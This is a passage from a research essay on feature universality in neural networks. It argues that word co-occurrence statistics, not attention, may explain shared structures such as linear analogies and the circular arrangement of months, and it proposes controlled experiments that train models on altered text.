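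Because the inputs were pictures, the experiment also shows why "text" is too broad a description of the cause. The result depended on how often items occurred and how they clustered, and researchers can arrange pictures to have the same properties. Those recurrent networks failed, but that doesn't mean every network without attention would.

### Deriving features from word counts

Some structure in language models follows from a table of how often words occur near one another. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) assumes that each word is a combination of attributes, such as royal or not and masculine or feminine, and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. Then for any nearby word a,

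P(a | king) / P(a | queen) = P(a | man) / P(a | woman)

because the shared attributes cancel in each ratio. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences. If a word's vector lists log P(a | word) for every a, the step from "queen" to "king" is therefore exactly the same as the step from "woman" to "man". Nothing in the derivation mentions attention.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) applies similar reasoning to symmetrical patterns of co-occurrence. The months of the year make a simple illustration. Suppose how often two months occur together depends only on the number of months between them, counting December and January as neighbours. The table of co-occurrences then has the same form as the covariance matrix of a row of pixels that wraps around, so its components are waves. If co-occurrence halves with each additional month, the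 constant component has a strength of 2.95, the wave that repeats once a year 1.98 and the wave that repeats twice 0.98. The once-a-year wave comes as a pair, a cosine and a sine, which together place month m at

(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

So the strongest pattern that distinguishes the months arranges them in a circle. The paper finds its predicted structures both in word embeddings, simple models that give each word one vector, and in deep transformers. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) makes a related claim about hierarchies of concepts, using Wikipedia co-occurrence counts that give more weight to nearer words.

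These derivations predict a structure from the data without reference to the architecture, as the Wiener filter did for locality in diffusion models. They are good evidence that text is enough to produce some of the geometry that language models share. But they concern only how a model arranges its representations of words. A table of co-occurrences ignores word order, so it can't account for induction, which depends on which token followed which.

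A language model won't have curve detectors, but the mathematics behind them may still apply. If the similarity of two curves depends only on the angle between them, sines and cosines are a natural way to represent a curve's orientation, as they are for the months of the year. Evidence from vision could therefore help predict the shape of a representation in a language model, though not its content.

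### Should shared data count as universality?

If all language models had the same features because they learned from similar text, those features would be universal enough for many purposes. Someone who builds a tool to find or change features in one model wants to know whether it will work on the next one, which will probably learn from similar text too. Whether the shared features come from attention or from the text would matter only if one of the two changed.

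Animals and quite different machines could also converge on similar features if facts about the world drive convergence. Text and photographs record the same world, and their regularities reflect facts that hold for any learner, such as the cycle of the months and the edges of solid objects. The Circuits group had a similar idea when it proposed looking for artificial features in the brain.

But a learner only receives a sample of the world, and that sample affects what it learns. DINOv3 models trained on everyday, satellite and cell images differed in how well they predicted brain activity. Text is even more selective, because it contains only what people chose to write down. A claim about all capable learners would need evidence from systems trained on very different data, which comparisons among models trained on web text can't provide.

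The original wording, "across models and tasks", doesn't specify how different the models may be. The disagreement is partly about the word "universal", but the choice of meaning has practical consequences. If the training text causes a feature, a tool that relies on it could fail on a transformer trained largely on simulated environments. If attention causes it, the tool could fail on a Mamba model trained on the same text. "Universal among transformers trained on web text" describes the current evidence much better than "universal" alone.

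### The missing experiment

The two-by-two design would separate these causes in language as it would in vision. It needs a transformer and a network without attention, each trained once on ordinary text and once on altered text, with the same tokens, objective and amount of training. *Towards Universality* covers the two networks trained on ordinary text, but a comparable pair trained on altered text is missing.

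The alteration should target the suspected cause. To test whether co-occurrence causes the circle of months, a researcher could randomly reassign the names of the months in every document, so that "January" means March in one document and August in another. All pairs of months would then occur together equally often on average, and months would lose their links with words such as "snow". If co-occurrence causes the circle, it should disappear from both architectures. The same reassignment in every document would not work, because it would only relabel the circle, much as shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves their correlations intact.

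Small changes to the training text might not be enough to remove these structures. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* reports that they survive substantial disturbance of the co-occurrence table because many other words help to maintain them. For example, words for weather and holidays could preserve the circle of months even if every sentence that mentions two months were deleted.

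Another useful alteration would be to shuffle the words within short stretches of text. This roughly preserves which words occur near one another but destroys their order, much as randomising a photograph's phases preserves its pixel correlations but destroys its edges. Features that depend only on co-occurrence should survive in both architectures, while induction should weaken in both. Attention sinks might well survive in the transformer. If they disappeared, ordinary word order would be one of their causes, and softmax alone would not explain them.

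Each of the four networks would need to be trained at least twice, from different random starts, because so few neurons recur even between GPT-2 models that differ only in this way. That makes at least eight networks for one alteration. This is feasible, since Sun and colleagues trained dozens of 7-billion-weight models for their study of sinks, and much smaller models would do for a first attempt. Shuffled text is also harder to predict, so a feature could disappear because the network had learned less overall. Training another pair on a smaller amount of ordinary text would help rule this out.
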